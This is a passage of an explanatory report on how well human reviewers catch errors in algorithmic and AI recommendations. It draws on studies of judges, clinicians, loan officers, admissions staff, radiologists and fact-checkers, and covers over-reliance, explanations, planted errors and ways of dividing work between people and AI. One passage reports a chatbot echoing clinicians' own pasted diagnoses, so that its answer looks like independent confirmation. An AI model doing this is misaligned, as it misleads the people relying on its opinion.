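Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh mark from the AI, according to Monash Business School. A school might choose these people to oversee a new marking system. But the comparison splits about a quarter of the sample into still smaller groups, so it needs repeating before a school uses it to choose reviewers. The researchers are now developing training that shows teachers when their own judgment is likely to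 go wrong, because they think telling people that AI makes mistakes is not enough.

In Bushway and colleagues' study of miscalculated sentencing recommendations, Maryland judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but followed mistakenly low ones for violent offences. An institution that tests its reviewers with errors in only one direction could therefore overestimate or underestimate how well they catch errors overall.

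### Advice that fits a stereotype

Reviewers may also check an output more or less carefully depending on whom it concerns. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports an experiment with about 900 people in the Netherlands. Participants showed "selective adherence", following advice more readily when it agreed with a stereotype about a group. They were just as selective when the same advice came from a human expert.

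Selective adherence can produce biased decisions from an unbiased algorithm. Suppose an algorithm wrongly predicts poor performance for 100 people in each of two groups. A reviewer who corrects 60 of the errors in one group and 40 in the other has treated the second group worse. Her overall detection rate of 50 per cent would not show this difference.

The pattern did not appear when Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the experiment with more than 1,300 Dutch civil servants. They suggest that a recent scandal, in which the Dutch authorities relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results to investigate parents who claimed childcare benefits, had made officials more aware of discrimination. This explanation is plausible, but the first result may also have been specific to the people who took part. The study is therefore good evidence that selective adherence can occur, but weak evidence that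 it is common among public officials.

### Two scores for the same applicant

A score can also vary for reasons unrelated to the person it describes. Two models that are equally accurate overall may disagree about an individual because their designers trained them on different years of data. If a reviewer follows whichever score she sees, that arbitrary choice of training data will decide who gets a place or a loan.

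*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment at a highly selective American university. During the pandemic, the university had stopped requiring standardised test scores and applications had risen. It therefore gave admissions officers a score from 1 to 10 for how likely each applicant was to be admitted, based on the university's past decisions.

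The researchers trained one model on the previous year's applicants and another on the previous two years'. The models had AUCs of 0.87 and 0.88 on earlier applicants, so neither was clearly better. But they gave different scores to 73 per cent of the 19,545 applicants in the experiment, and those scores differed by about two points on average. For each applicant, the researchers chose at random which model's score the officers saw.

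Among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the probability of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect did not grow steadily as the models disagreed more, and the researchers found no sign of it among applicants with the highest scores, who were the most likely to get in.

Lee and colleagues conclude that which score the officers saw had little effect on their decisions, and calculate that an effect of more than about one percentage point is unlikely. But only about 4 per cent of these applicants were admitted when officers saw the lower score, so an increase of one point would raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter. The experiment rules out the possibility that officers simply follow the score, but not a modest influence that would matter a great deal to the applicants.

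It also provides no direct evidence that officers catch errors. Neither score was wrong, and there is no agreed right answer about who deserves a place. Officers might have studied each application and given the score a sensible weight, or they might have barely looked at the score. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate these two explanations of the result.

Officers could easily give the score little weight because they also had essays and recommendation letters, and no score automatically admitted or rejected anyone. The university presented the score as a rough guide to which applications to read first, or to strong ones that might otherwise get too little attention. In a system where a score of 8 guaranteed an interview, the same two-point disagreement could decide whether an applicant got one before anyone had read the essays.

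Lee and colleagues cite a randomised trial of another university programme, student advising at Georgia State University. In it, Schechtman and colleagues estimate that advisers plausibly used facts the algorithm lacked to choose about two-thirds of the students they helped. As with the bail judges who relied on defendants' addresses, this does not show that the advisers used the extra information well.

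### When staff almost never override

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a computerised questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could receive. Clerks could change the profile, but they did so in fewer than one case in 100, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group.

That figure alone does not prove rubber-stamping, because the record does not show how many profiles were wrong. Clerks who changed 1 in 200 profiles could have corrected every error if only 1 in 200 was wrong, but they would have missed at least 97 per cent of the errors if 1 in 5 was wrong.

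The record could also miss some disagreements. If the clerk who asks the questions also types in the answers, she can change an answer to get the profile she wants. The computer will then record that she accepted its recommendation. An agency that makes formal overrides slow or risky for staff may encourage them to change answers instead.

The few overrides may not have gone to the worst cases. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people who monitored an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate. A clerk who changes one profile in 200 might be correcting obvious mistakes or helping people who complain loudly.

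To find out, an agency could ask experienced advisers to repeat the interviews without seeing the original profiles. They would need to interview everyone whose profile a clerk had changed and a random sample of the rest. The agency would also need to compare each person's questionnaire answers from the two interviews, because a wrong profile may come from a wrong answer rather than from the scoring rule.

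## Choosing which cases and which reviewers

If reviewers make an algorithm's decisions worse overall, an institution can limit review to the cases where it helps, or look for better reviewers, instead of ending human review. Either way, it needs evidence about which reviewers improve decisions and in which cases.

### Who does better alone

The broadest evidence comes from the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which drew 370 results from experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI scored 0.23 standard deviations below the better of the two alone. That average combines a gain of 0.46 when people alone outperformed the AI with a loss of 0.54 when the AI alone outperformed people.

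A person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems, so the review is relevant to human checks. About 85 per cent of the results came from tasks in which people chose among fixed options, and there the combination did worse by 0.27. In tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, it did better by 0.19, but that gain could be due to chance. Explanations, displays of the AI's confidence and the type of participant made no clear difference.

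The review compares different experiments, so other differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap between 0.46 and −0.54. An institution should therefore test its staff and its algorithm separately on the same cases before deciding who reviews what.

Average accuracy can't show which cases humans should review. A doctor who is less accurate than an algorithm overall may still know something decisive about a few patients.

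### Testing for extra knowledge

Accuracy is a poor test of whether a doctor knows something the algorithm does not. She might notice an important sign at the bedside but weigh the recorded facts so badly that her predictions are less accurate than a formula's. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) proposes a test that can detect her extra knowledge even when she is less accurate.

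The test uses pairs of patients with identical records. Any algorithm that relies only on those records must give both patients the same score. If the doctor admits one and sends the other home, she has either used information outside the record or chosen arbitrarily. The researchers swap her two decisions and check whether the number of errors changes.

| Pair | Doctor admitted | Who needed admission | Effect of swapping her decisions |
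|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Patient A | Patient A | Two more errors |
| 2 | Patient B | Patient B | Two more errors |
| 3 | Patient A | Patient B | Two fewer errors |
| 4 | Both | Patient A | No change |
| 5 | Patient B | Neither | No change |

Only pairs 1 to 3 are informative, because both the decisions and the outcomes differ. If the doctor knew nothing beyond the record, she would be as likely to pick the wrong patient as the right one in each of these pairs. The researchers therefore swap the two decisions in every pair with a 50% chance, count the errors, and repeat this many times. If the shuffled decisions almost never do as well as the real ones, the doctor probably knows something beyond the record.

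In the table, she picked the right patient in two of three informative pairs. Guessing by coin flip would do at least that well half the time. If she had been right in 18 of 20 pairs, guessing would do as well or better only about once in 5,000 sets of 20 flips.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients with gastrointestinal bleeding who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals between 2014 and 2018. The Glasgow-Blatchford score estimates these patients' risk from nine facts, such as blood pressure and pulse. The researchers counted admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return to hospital within 30 days.

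By this standard, doctors were right for 55 per cent of patients. A rule of admitting everyone with a score of 2 or more would have been right for 60 per cent. The rule would have admitted 98 per cent of the patients who needed admission, compared with 99 per cent for the doctors.

Yet the doctors seemed to know things the score left out. Among 1,000 pairs of patients who matched on all nine facts, 44 were informative, and the doctors had picked the right patient in 42 of them. But this knowledge affected few decisions. If a coin flip had determined which patient in each pair got which of the doctors' decisions, about 40 more of the 2,000 decisions would have been wrong, raising the error rate by two percentage points.

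Some of the apparent knowledge could come from the admissions themselves, since doctors can treat a patient more readily in hospital than at home. The researchers think this problem is small because they could see which discharged patients returned, and because a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decided on urgent treatment.

Even if doctors do know something the score leaves out, that may not justify a human check. The Glasgow-Blatchford score ignores blood thinners, for example, which make severe bleeding more likely. If doctors were mainly asking about those, the hospital could add blood thinners to the score. The test also cannot show whether doctors who see the score would override it in the right cases.

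### Finding the cases where people help

A hospital would also like to know which patients need a doctor's opinion. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, looked for these patients in the same emergency-room data. They found 669 groups of patients with identical records, but most groups had only a few people. If a hospital tested each group at the usual 5 per cent level, about 33 could seem, by chance, to show that doctors knew something the records didn't contain.

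The researchers therefore formed larger groups, putting patients together if no model of a chosen type could predict well which of them would fare worse. With small decision trees, which sort patients by a few yes-or-no questions, seven groups were enough. A hospital can check whether doctors' opinions predict outcomes within each group, and ask for opinions only in the groups where they do.

*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) calculates how much such an opinion can improve a prediction. Suppose half the patients in a group have a condition and no model can distinguish them from the rest. A model's best forecast is then 50 per cent for every patient, which gives an average squared error of 0.25. Suppose also that a doctor suspects the condition in half the patients, and that 70 per cent of those patients have it, compared with 30 per cent of the others.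 A formula that uses her opinion can forecast 70 per cent for the patients she suspects and 30 per cent for the others, which lowers the average squared error to 0.21.

The researchers prove that the reduction is at least

4 × (covariance of opinion and outcome)²,

apart from a small allowance for groups that a model can partly separate. Covariance measures how closely two things vary together. In this example it is 0.1, so the reduction is 4 × 0.01 = 0.04. If the doctor's opinion is unrelated to the outcome, the formula ignores it.

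In a chest X-ray task, people were no more accurate than the algorithms on average, but their judgment improved predictions for a group making up nearly 30 per cent of patients. This method uses the doctor's opinion as an input rather than giving her the final say. Like the casework readers in Meehl's book, she may be better at supplying useful information than at combining it.

### Rating individual reviewers

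Angelova and colleagues found that about one in ten of the bail judges they studied did better than the tool, but they could not say with confidence which ones. Other institutions that try to pick out their best reviewers will often have the same difficulty.

Suppose a bank wants to know whether a loan officer's override precision is 60 per cent or only 50, at which her overrides leave accuracy unchanged. It will accept a 5 per cent risk of wrongly concluding that an officer with 50 per cent precision is better or worse than that. It also wants an 80 per cent chance of recognising one with 60 per cent. The number of overrides it needs, all with known results, is about

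[(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)]² = 194.

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent risk and the 0.84 to the 80 per cent chance. The bank would need 47 overrides to recognise an officer with 70 per cent precision, but 783 to recognise one with 55 per cent.

A loan officer who reviews 1,000 cases a year and overrides the algorithm in 10 per cent of them makes 100 overrides. If the bank learns the results of only half, it will need almost four years to collect results for 194 overrides, and by then it may have replaced the algorithm. If it cares more about one type of error, it will need enough overrides of both approvals and refusals. It will also have no results for the loans the officer refused.

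Testing many officers will make some look better than average by chance. If 100 officers all have a true precision of 50 per cent, the test will wrongly single out about five, two or three of them for seeming better than the rest.

The bank can make better use of short records by pooling. It estimates each officer's precision as a compromise between her own record and the average for all officers, and gives her own record a weight of

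V ÷ (V + 0.25 ÷ n),

where n is her number of overrides and V is the variance in true precision among officers. Suppose the average is 50 per cent and the standard deviation of officers' true precision is 5 percentage points, so V is 0.0025. An officer who was right in 14 of 20 overrides has a record of 70 per cent, but its weight is only one-sixth, so the pooled estimate is 53 per cent. If she had been right in 140 of 200, the weight would be two-thirds and the estimate 63 per cent.

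Pooling can mislead if officers who seldom override differ from the rest. An officer who overrides only when she finds a clear mistake may have very high precision, and pooling would pull her estimate down towards that of less careful colleagues. The bank could reduce this problem by comparing her with others who override about as often. If no officer makes many overrides, the bank can still combine everyone's overrides to find out whether review helps overall, without ranking anyone.

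### Sending people the uncertain cases

Many proposals would automate the cases where the algorithm is confident and give people the rest. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested this in an online fact-checking experiment. Agarwal and Moehring also worked on the chest X-ray experiment in which AI predictions did not help radiologists.

In a July 2024 study, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. They could search the web, earned more for accurate answers, and saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. The researchers had adjusted these estimates to match how often such statements were true, so a person who followed an estimate of x would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger.

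Participants were right 73.5 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as if they had copied the AI. When the AI gave a statement a 50 per cent chance, they did better than it, and were right 62 per cent of the time. But when it gave a probability below 33 per cent or above 69 per cent, they would have done better to follow it.

The researchers used these cut-offs to design a policy, then tested it in September 2024 with new participants.

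| Who decides | Right answers |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% |

Dividing the statements between people and the AI beat both the AI alone and people who could overrule it on every statement. It also cut the average time people spent per statement from about 45 seconds to 20. Showing people the AI's probability for the uncertain statements made no clear difference. The best possible way of combining people's answers with the AI's would have reached only 75.3 per cent, so dividing the statements achieved nearly all the possible improvement.

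Agarwal and colleagues calculate that adapting the policy to differences between participants would have added little. This suggests the choice of cases mattered more here than tailoring the policy to each person, but it doesn't show what an employer could gain by replacing its weakest reviewers. The cut-offs are also based on decisions by laypeople who were overconfident in their own judgment. Professionals may make different mistakes, so an institution would have to find its own cut-offs.

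People have less to add when the AI is more accurate. In an August 2026 version of the paper, GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model with web access, was right about 86.4 per cent of statements. The researchers predict that giving people the 13.9 per cent it was unsure about would raise accuracy only to 86.7 per cent, while letting people overrule it on every statement would lower accuracy to 83.0 per cent. They assume that people would respond to a given probability from the new model as they did to the same probability from the old one. But the statements a stronger AI is unsure about may also be harder for people, which could eliminate even the small gain.

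### When confidence is a poor guide

Under this policy, nobody checks the cases where the AI is confident but wrong. If Allegheny County had automatically closed reports with low scores, for example, it could have missed some families whose scores the software fault had lowered. An agency that automates confident cases can guard against such mistakes by having staff review a random sample of those cases.

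Human review can also be useful when several algorithms agree, because models trained on similar data can all make the same mistake. In Alur and colleagues' experiments, human judgment added substantial information even where several models made the same prediction.

It may seem sensible to follow whichever of the doctor and the algorithm is more confident, but this can be worse than following either one throughout. Suppose each gives every one of 150 patients either a 90 or a 20 per cent chance of being ill, and the patients fall into these groups:

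| Forecasts | Patients | Actually ill |
|---|---|---|
| Both 90% | 90 | 90 |
| Doctor 90%, algorithm 20% | 10 | 0 |
| Doctor 20%, algorithm 90% | 10 | 0 |
| Both 20% | 40 | 10 |

Each forecaster is well calibrated. Of the 100 patients it gives a 90 per cent chance of being ill, 90 are ill, and of the 50 it gives a 20 per cent chance, 10 are ill. Each forecaster is also right about 130 of the 150 patients. A 20 per cent forecast implies 80 per cent confidence that the patient is healthy, so the rule follows the more confident 90 per cent forecast in all 20 disagreements. Those 20 patients are all healthy, so the rule is wrong each time and gets only 120 patients right.

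*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves a general version of this point. Without further assumptions, a rule for combining such forecasts is reliable only if it essentially always defers to the same forecaster. The paper suggests that collaboration can still work if one party steps in only for obvious cases. Meehl's broken leg would be one, but a forecaster's high confidence is not enough to make a case obvious. Institutions that want to go beyond obvious cases need data on how their own reviewers and algorithm perform together.

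An institution can also divide work by type of case rather than by confidence. A lender might send officers only applications from firms with no public accounts or online presence, where soft information is more likely to help. Staff can easily understand such a rule, but the lender has to check that officers improve those decisions. Little research has tested this kind of division. Only three experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' review assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. On average, the combination did better than either alone by 0.22 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.42 to 0.87.

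### Allowing overrides of denials only

In *Error in the Loop*, Copus, Spackman and Laqueur (2025) propose allowing overrides in only one direction. A reviewer could grant parole or a loan that the algorithm had denied, but could not deny one that it had granted.

They accept that most overrides are mistakes, but argue that mistakes can produce useful data. An algorithm needs new data to stay accurate, and if it makes every decision, the only new outcomes come from people it approves. For example, a lender's algorithm might refuse everyone who has been in a job for less than a year. Even if such people become reliable borrowers, there will be no data to show it. When a loan officer approves some of them, the lender sees who repays. When she refuses someone the algorithm would have approved, the lender doesn't learn whether that person would have repaid.

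Copus and colleagues simulated overrides of denials with data on parole, credit and law-school admissions. In all three, the overrides significantly improved the predictive value of the new data. They also consider the reform politically realistic because people most want human oversight when an algorithm denies someone a benefit.

A ban on harsher overrides might also prevent a common human error. Laqueur and Copus estimated that a parole board could have more than doubled its release rate without increasing arrests. If so, the board was keeping many low-risk people in prison, and reviewers with similar habits would do less harm if they could override the algorithm only to release someone.

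However, collecting the data means accepting some losses or harm. Suppose a lender earns 800 yuan on each repaid loan and loses 5,000 on each default. If officers approve 50 refused applicants and 15 default, the lender earns 28,000 yuan from the others and loses 75,000. The net loss of 47,000 yuan may be worthwhile if the 50 outcomes improve thousands of later decisions. In parole decisions, the harm may include new crimes, and the victims gain nothing from a more accurate algorithm.

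The proposal would also stop reviewers from correcting wrongful approvals. A parole board member who hears a prisoner threaten his former wife could not keep him in prison if the algorithm had recommended release. A state could make exceptions for a few specified facts, but reviewers might stretch the exceptions to cover ordinary disagreements with the algorithm.

Skilled reviewers also make the data less representative, because they do not choose people at random. Suppose 30 per cent of a group of refused applicants would default, but officers use soft information to pick out a few with a default rate of 10 per cent. An algorithm trained on those approvals using only the recorded facts may rate the whole group as safe and start approving everyone in it. Overrides are most representative of refused applicants when officers choose no better than chance. Random approvals would avoid the problem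 but lose the benefit of the officers' skill. An institution that relies on skilled officers should record their reasons and keep those cases separate in the training data.

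## Arranging the review so that errors are caught

Once an institution has chosen its reviewers and their cases, it has to decide what the reviewers see, in what order, and what happens to them if they are wrong. Many of these choices mainly change how often reviewers agree with the algorithm, so researchers have to measure agreement separately for correct and incorrect outputs.

### Judging before or after seeing the output

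Some designers ask reviewers to record their own judgment first, so that the algorithm can't shape it. *Who Goes First?* (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists at the company Mars, who checked 40 animal X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the X-ray. The other eight saw the output only after making a provisional diagnosis, which they could then revise.

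The results are clearest for findings on which experts seldom disagree. When the AI was wrong about these, radiologists who judged first were right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for those who saw the output immediately. When the AI was right, those who judged first did slightly worse (94 per cent against 96). The four-point gap could easily be due to chance, but the pattern is what one would expect if judging first simply made people follow the AI less. The eight radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional judgments, which was about 5 per cent of the judgments that conflicted with the AI.

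When people have already chosen an answer, their confidence in it may affect whether they change it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 disagreements between an AI and 27 participants. For each extra point of confidence participants had in their own answer, on a five-point scale, the odds that they adopted the AI's answer fell by 42 per cent, even after the researchers accounted for whether the person and the AI were right.

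In a trial with 70 clinicians, Everett, Bunning and Chen, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, found little difference between using a customised GPT model from the start and consulting it after forming a view. Accuracy was 85 per cent for clinicians who started with the model, 82 per cent for those who consulted it second, and 75 per cent for those with only the usual resources. The model helped, but these figures don't measure how well clinicians caught its errors.

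The trial also exposed a risk in asking an AI for a second opinion. Clinicians in that group pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. According to The Brighter Side's *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, the AI's output repeated all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48 per cent of a sample of these cases, compared with 3 per cent when the AI answered first. A doctor might mistake a partly copied answer for independent confirmation. A hospital could avoid the problem by having the AI answer before it receives the doctor's view.

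### Scores, flags and confidence figures

The veterinary experiment also shows how much a recommendation can influence reviewers beyond the score itself. Radiologists saw the AI's confidence in each finding, with a red flag if it was at least 60 per cent. Those who saw this output from the start reported 20 per cent of findings just below the cut-off and 48 per cent of those just above it, a jump of 28 percentage points. The jump was 15 points among those who made their own diagnosis before seeing the output. Since they rarely revised their diagnoses, most of their jump probably reflects real differences between the X-rays. The flag seems to account for the 13-point difference between the groups, much as Kentucky's recommendations influenced judges who already had the scores.

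A figure for the algorithm's confidence could direct reviewers' attention to likely errors without recommending anything. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, crowdworkers judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative. Those who saw an AI's answer and its confidence were right 89 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for people alone and 84 per cent for the AI alone. The experiment had no group that saw the answer without the confidence figure, so it can't show how much the figure contributed.

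The researchers had adjusted the confidence figures to match how often the AI was right. Of its eight errors in 50 reviews, seven fell in the half where it was less confident. Someone who studied only those 25 reviews would have seen all the errors except the one about which the AI was confident. A system whose confidence didn't track its errors would help reviewers much less, and might reassure them when it was wrong.

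People don't always make good use of an AI's stated confidence. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that it was a weak predictor of whether people switched to the AI's answer. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) found that, in breast cancer care, low AI confidence made clinicians agree with the AI less and take longer over a diagnosis. This caution is useful if the AI is often wrong when its confidence is low, but otherwise it wastes time.

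More information can also make people worse at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. This tended to happen in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* when people also saw predicted outcomes. Showing an AI's two best answers instead of one may not help much, because people may fixate on the first. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) suggests this may have happened on some sets of difficult questions, where the correct answer was often the AI's second suggestion.

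### Explanations

The beer-review experiment was one of three in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, each with about 100 people in every condition. The other two used book reviews and law-school admission questions. Some participants saw the AI's answer and confidence along with an explanation, which was either highlighted words in the review or a short argument for the answer. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the tasks. For beer reviews, accuracy was 88 per cent with an explanation and 89 per cent without.

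This average combined two opposite effects. Explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when it was right, but less accurate on beer reviews and law-school questions when it was wrong. Participants had a financial incentive to outperform the AI on the reviews, where the largest bonuses went only to people who did. The researchers also tried giving arguments for the two most likely answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then followed the AI less often in those cases, but overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

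Letting people see how a model works can distract them from the case itself. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), crowdworkers estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a simple formula. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see the formula gave estimates closer to its inflated price than people who saw only the prediction. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices typical of the whole country, produced the same result.

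It disappeared in a third experiment, in which 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model. In a fourth, with 800 people, some participants saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They deviated more from the model's inflated prices, and seeing the formula no longer made a clear difference. A system can give such a warning without detecting its own error, because it only has to detect that a case is unusual. But the model overpriced both apartments that carried the warning, so the experiment can't show whether people would also start rejecting good predictions for unusual cases.

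Language models can write a fluent explanation for almost any answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how such explanations affected 308 people. Explanations made them rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. But they relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself. Similarly, the loan officers corrected more errors when an algorithm's reasons conflicted with its recommendation.

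Sources help only if reviewers use them. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a study in which 77 people worked with a language model that researchers had supplied with plausible misinformation. The participants who relied most on the model often copied whole paragraphs and did not read the task carefully, and they sometimes accepted the misinformation even after hesitating over it. An institution could make checking easier by linking each claim to the exact passage in the file, but it would still need to test whether reviewers open the links.

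### Making people stop and think

Designers can also make it harder for people to accept an output without thinking about it. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three ways of doing this with 199 crowdworkers. In one, people made a decision before seeing the AI's suggestion. In another, they saw the suggestion only if they requested it, and in the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it. The task was to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a picture of a meal, then replace it. A simulated AI misidentified that ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

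| Share who picked the right ingredient | All meals | Meals where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| AI with an ordinary explanation | 56% | 8% |
| AI with a method that forced thought | 57% | 27% |

The methods reduced the share of people who followed a wrong suggestion from 64 to 48 per cent. People using them still did far worse on the meals with wrong suggestions than people who had no AI.

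The table also implies that people did about 5 points worse on the meals where the AI was right. A gain of 19 points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong would by itself have raised overall accuracy by almost 5 points, but it rose by only 1. The methods helped people detect errors more than they made them reject good advice, but at those rates they would raise overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than about a fifth of the time.

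Waiting 30 seconds for each output would take 50 minutes out of a day with 100 cases. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and the more they liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. A satisfaction survey could therefore lead an institution to choose the wrong design. On meals where the AI was wrong, the forcing designs significantly improved the choice of both ingredient and replacement only among people who enjoy demanding mental work.

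A more promising method is to have the AI ask questions. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that such questions made people more likely to follow correct suggestions and less likely to follow incorrect ones, whereas written explanations made no significant difference. Institutions still need to know whether the effect lasts once reviewers have seen the same kinds of question hundreds of times.

### Feedback, training and workload

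Reviewers might learn where an algorithm fails if they saw the results of past cases. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review and concluded that explanations help mainly when people also receive feedback. It cites a survey in which only 6 of 124 studies provided feedback.

But feedback does not always help. Green and Chen's participants lost the benefit of advice when they saw each outcome. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, people learned after every answer whether they had been right, yet explanations still did not help them. Feedback probably teaches most when errors follow a pattern people can recognise, as when a model always overprices bathrooms.

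Training can teach such patterns directly. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), people learned rules about when to rely on an AI, such as when an image was too blurry to judge for themselves. On a set of knowledge questions, accuracy was about 75 per cent with or without this training. The researchers suggest that training had little left to improve because the AI was much better than people at these questions and already gave explanations.

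General warnings seem even less useful. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes an experiment in which warning people about AI as a source of information reduced their trust in it but not the influence of its false claims on their reasoning. Training staff to be suspicious of AI could therefore change their survey answers without helping them catch more errors.

The fewer errors an algorithm makes, the more reviewing it resembles airport screening, where staff search many harmless bags for a rare weapon. When targets are rare, people become less inclined to report them and miss a larger share. Their attention also fades. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, reports that performance in such tasks often declines within 30 minutes. It cites a study in which airport screeners with a high workload detected fewer threats after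 ten minutes.

Reviewing loan applications differs from screening because an application contains no hidden object that proves the algorithm wrong. The screening evidence is still a reason to compare how often reviewers catch errors at the start and end of a shift, and on quiet and busy days, before setting a quota.

### Pay, reasons and blame

Bonuses for accuracy have had mixed results. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), a bonus made people with AI advice more accurate because they overrode the advice more often. But *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that a bonus neither raised overall accuracy nor significantly reduced over-reliance. A bonus also made no clear difference to the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment. The improvement in the first study may not carry over to an AI that makes fewer errors.

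An accuracy bonus also does little to discourage copying if the AI is usually right, since copying earns most of the money with no effort. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) tested paying people to decide independently. Among 180 participants, this reduced over-reliance on the AI and improved the joint results of people and AI. An employer would have to design such a payment carefully, because staff could earn it by disagreeing with the AI for the sake of it.

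Many institutions require a written reason for an override. Having to give reasons can make people think harder, and *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) lists it among the methods that have reduced over-reliance. But if only overrides need a reason, as in Kentucky, accepting a doubtful output becomes the easier choice. Institutions could reduce this imbalance by also asking for reasons in a random sample of acceptances.

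Making the reviewer fully responsible doesn't seem to be enough either. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) had 96 Chinese physicians diagnose ten written cases, then see advice from GPT-5.2. Physicians who read that they bore full responsibility were right 59.6 per cent of the time, compared with 59.2 per cent for a control group. Those who read that they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers were right 49.6 per cent of the time, a drop that could be due to chance. The confidence of physicians in the shared-responsibility group was also a much poorer guide to whether they were right.

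A fourth group saw a reminder about responsibility whenever their diagnosis differed from the AI's, and 71.7 per cent of their final diagnoses were right. They revised their diagnoses about as often as the group with shared responsibility but were far more accurate, so they probably chose better when to revise. The result is encouraging, but each group had only 24 physicians. Liu and Wu did not report how often physicians rejected wrong advice, and they warn that doctors may come to ignore the reminders. When a physician and the AI agreed, the physician went straight on to the next patient, so the reminder could not expose errors they shared.

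None of the groups worked under a rule that punishes only reviewers who override the algorithm. Albright's account of Kentucky suggests that such a rule would push reviewers towards the algorithm's answer, whether or not it is right.

### Planted cases as a continuing check

An institution can keep testing its reviewers by mixing planted errors into their ordinary work. Airports already do something similar with software called threat image projection, which inserts pictures of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray images of real luggage. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues report that many airports use it to measure how well screeners detect threats. Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea, which is older than airport screening, to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

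The software also makes threats less rare and gives screeners feedback they would otherwise seldom get. *Examining Threat Image Projection Artifacts and Related Issues* (2018) states that the software increases screeners' attention and motivation, but only if the pictures look realistic. If screeners can recognise a planted gun by its odd edges, the test measures how well they spot fakes. A planted loan recommendation would likewise have to look real, and the lender would have to withdraw it before it affected a customer.

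In tests that planted errors in AI output, human reviewers have caught a low share of them. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians checked AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors and about the same share of the omissions.

Detection also depends on the size of the planted errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos and then checked an AI's ratings. They detected 29 per cent of planted errors of two points, 41 per cent of three-point errors and 55 per cent of four-point errors. An institution that plants only glaring errors will overestimate how well its reviewers detect errors. The experts agreed less with wrong ratings than with right ones, but revised their own ratings about equally often after seeing either (21 and 17 per cent). Leaving a sound rating unchanged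 is the right response to a planted error, so a test should record whether the final decision was right as well as whether the reviewer noticed the error.

A few planted cases give only a rough estimate of one reviewer's detection rate. If she catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be from about 40 to 80 per cent. If she catches 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50 to 70 per cent.

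### A second reader

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a person and an AI judge each case separately, instead of the person reviewing the AI's advice. If they agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer.

The researchers estimated the results by recombining more than 41,000 judgments from ten datasets, on subjects including skin cancer, fake videos and rearrest. On average, the arrangement was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice. Its advantage came from disagreements in which the AI was right.

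| Final decision was right after an initial disagreement | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
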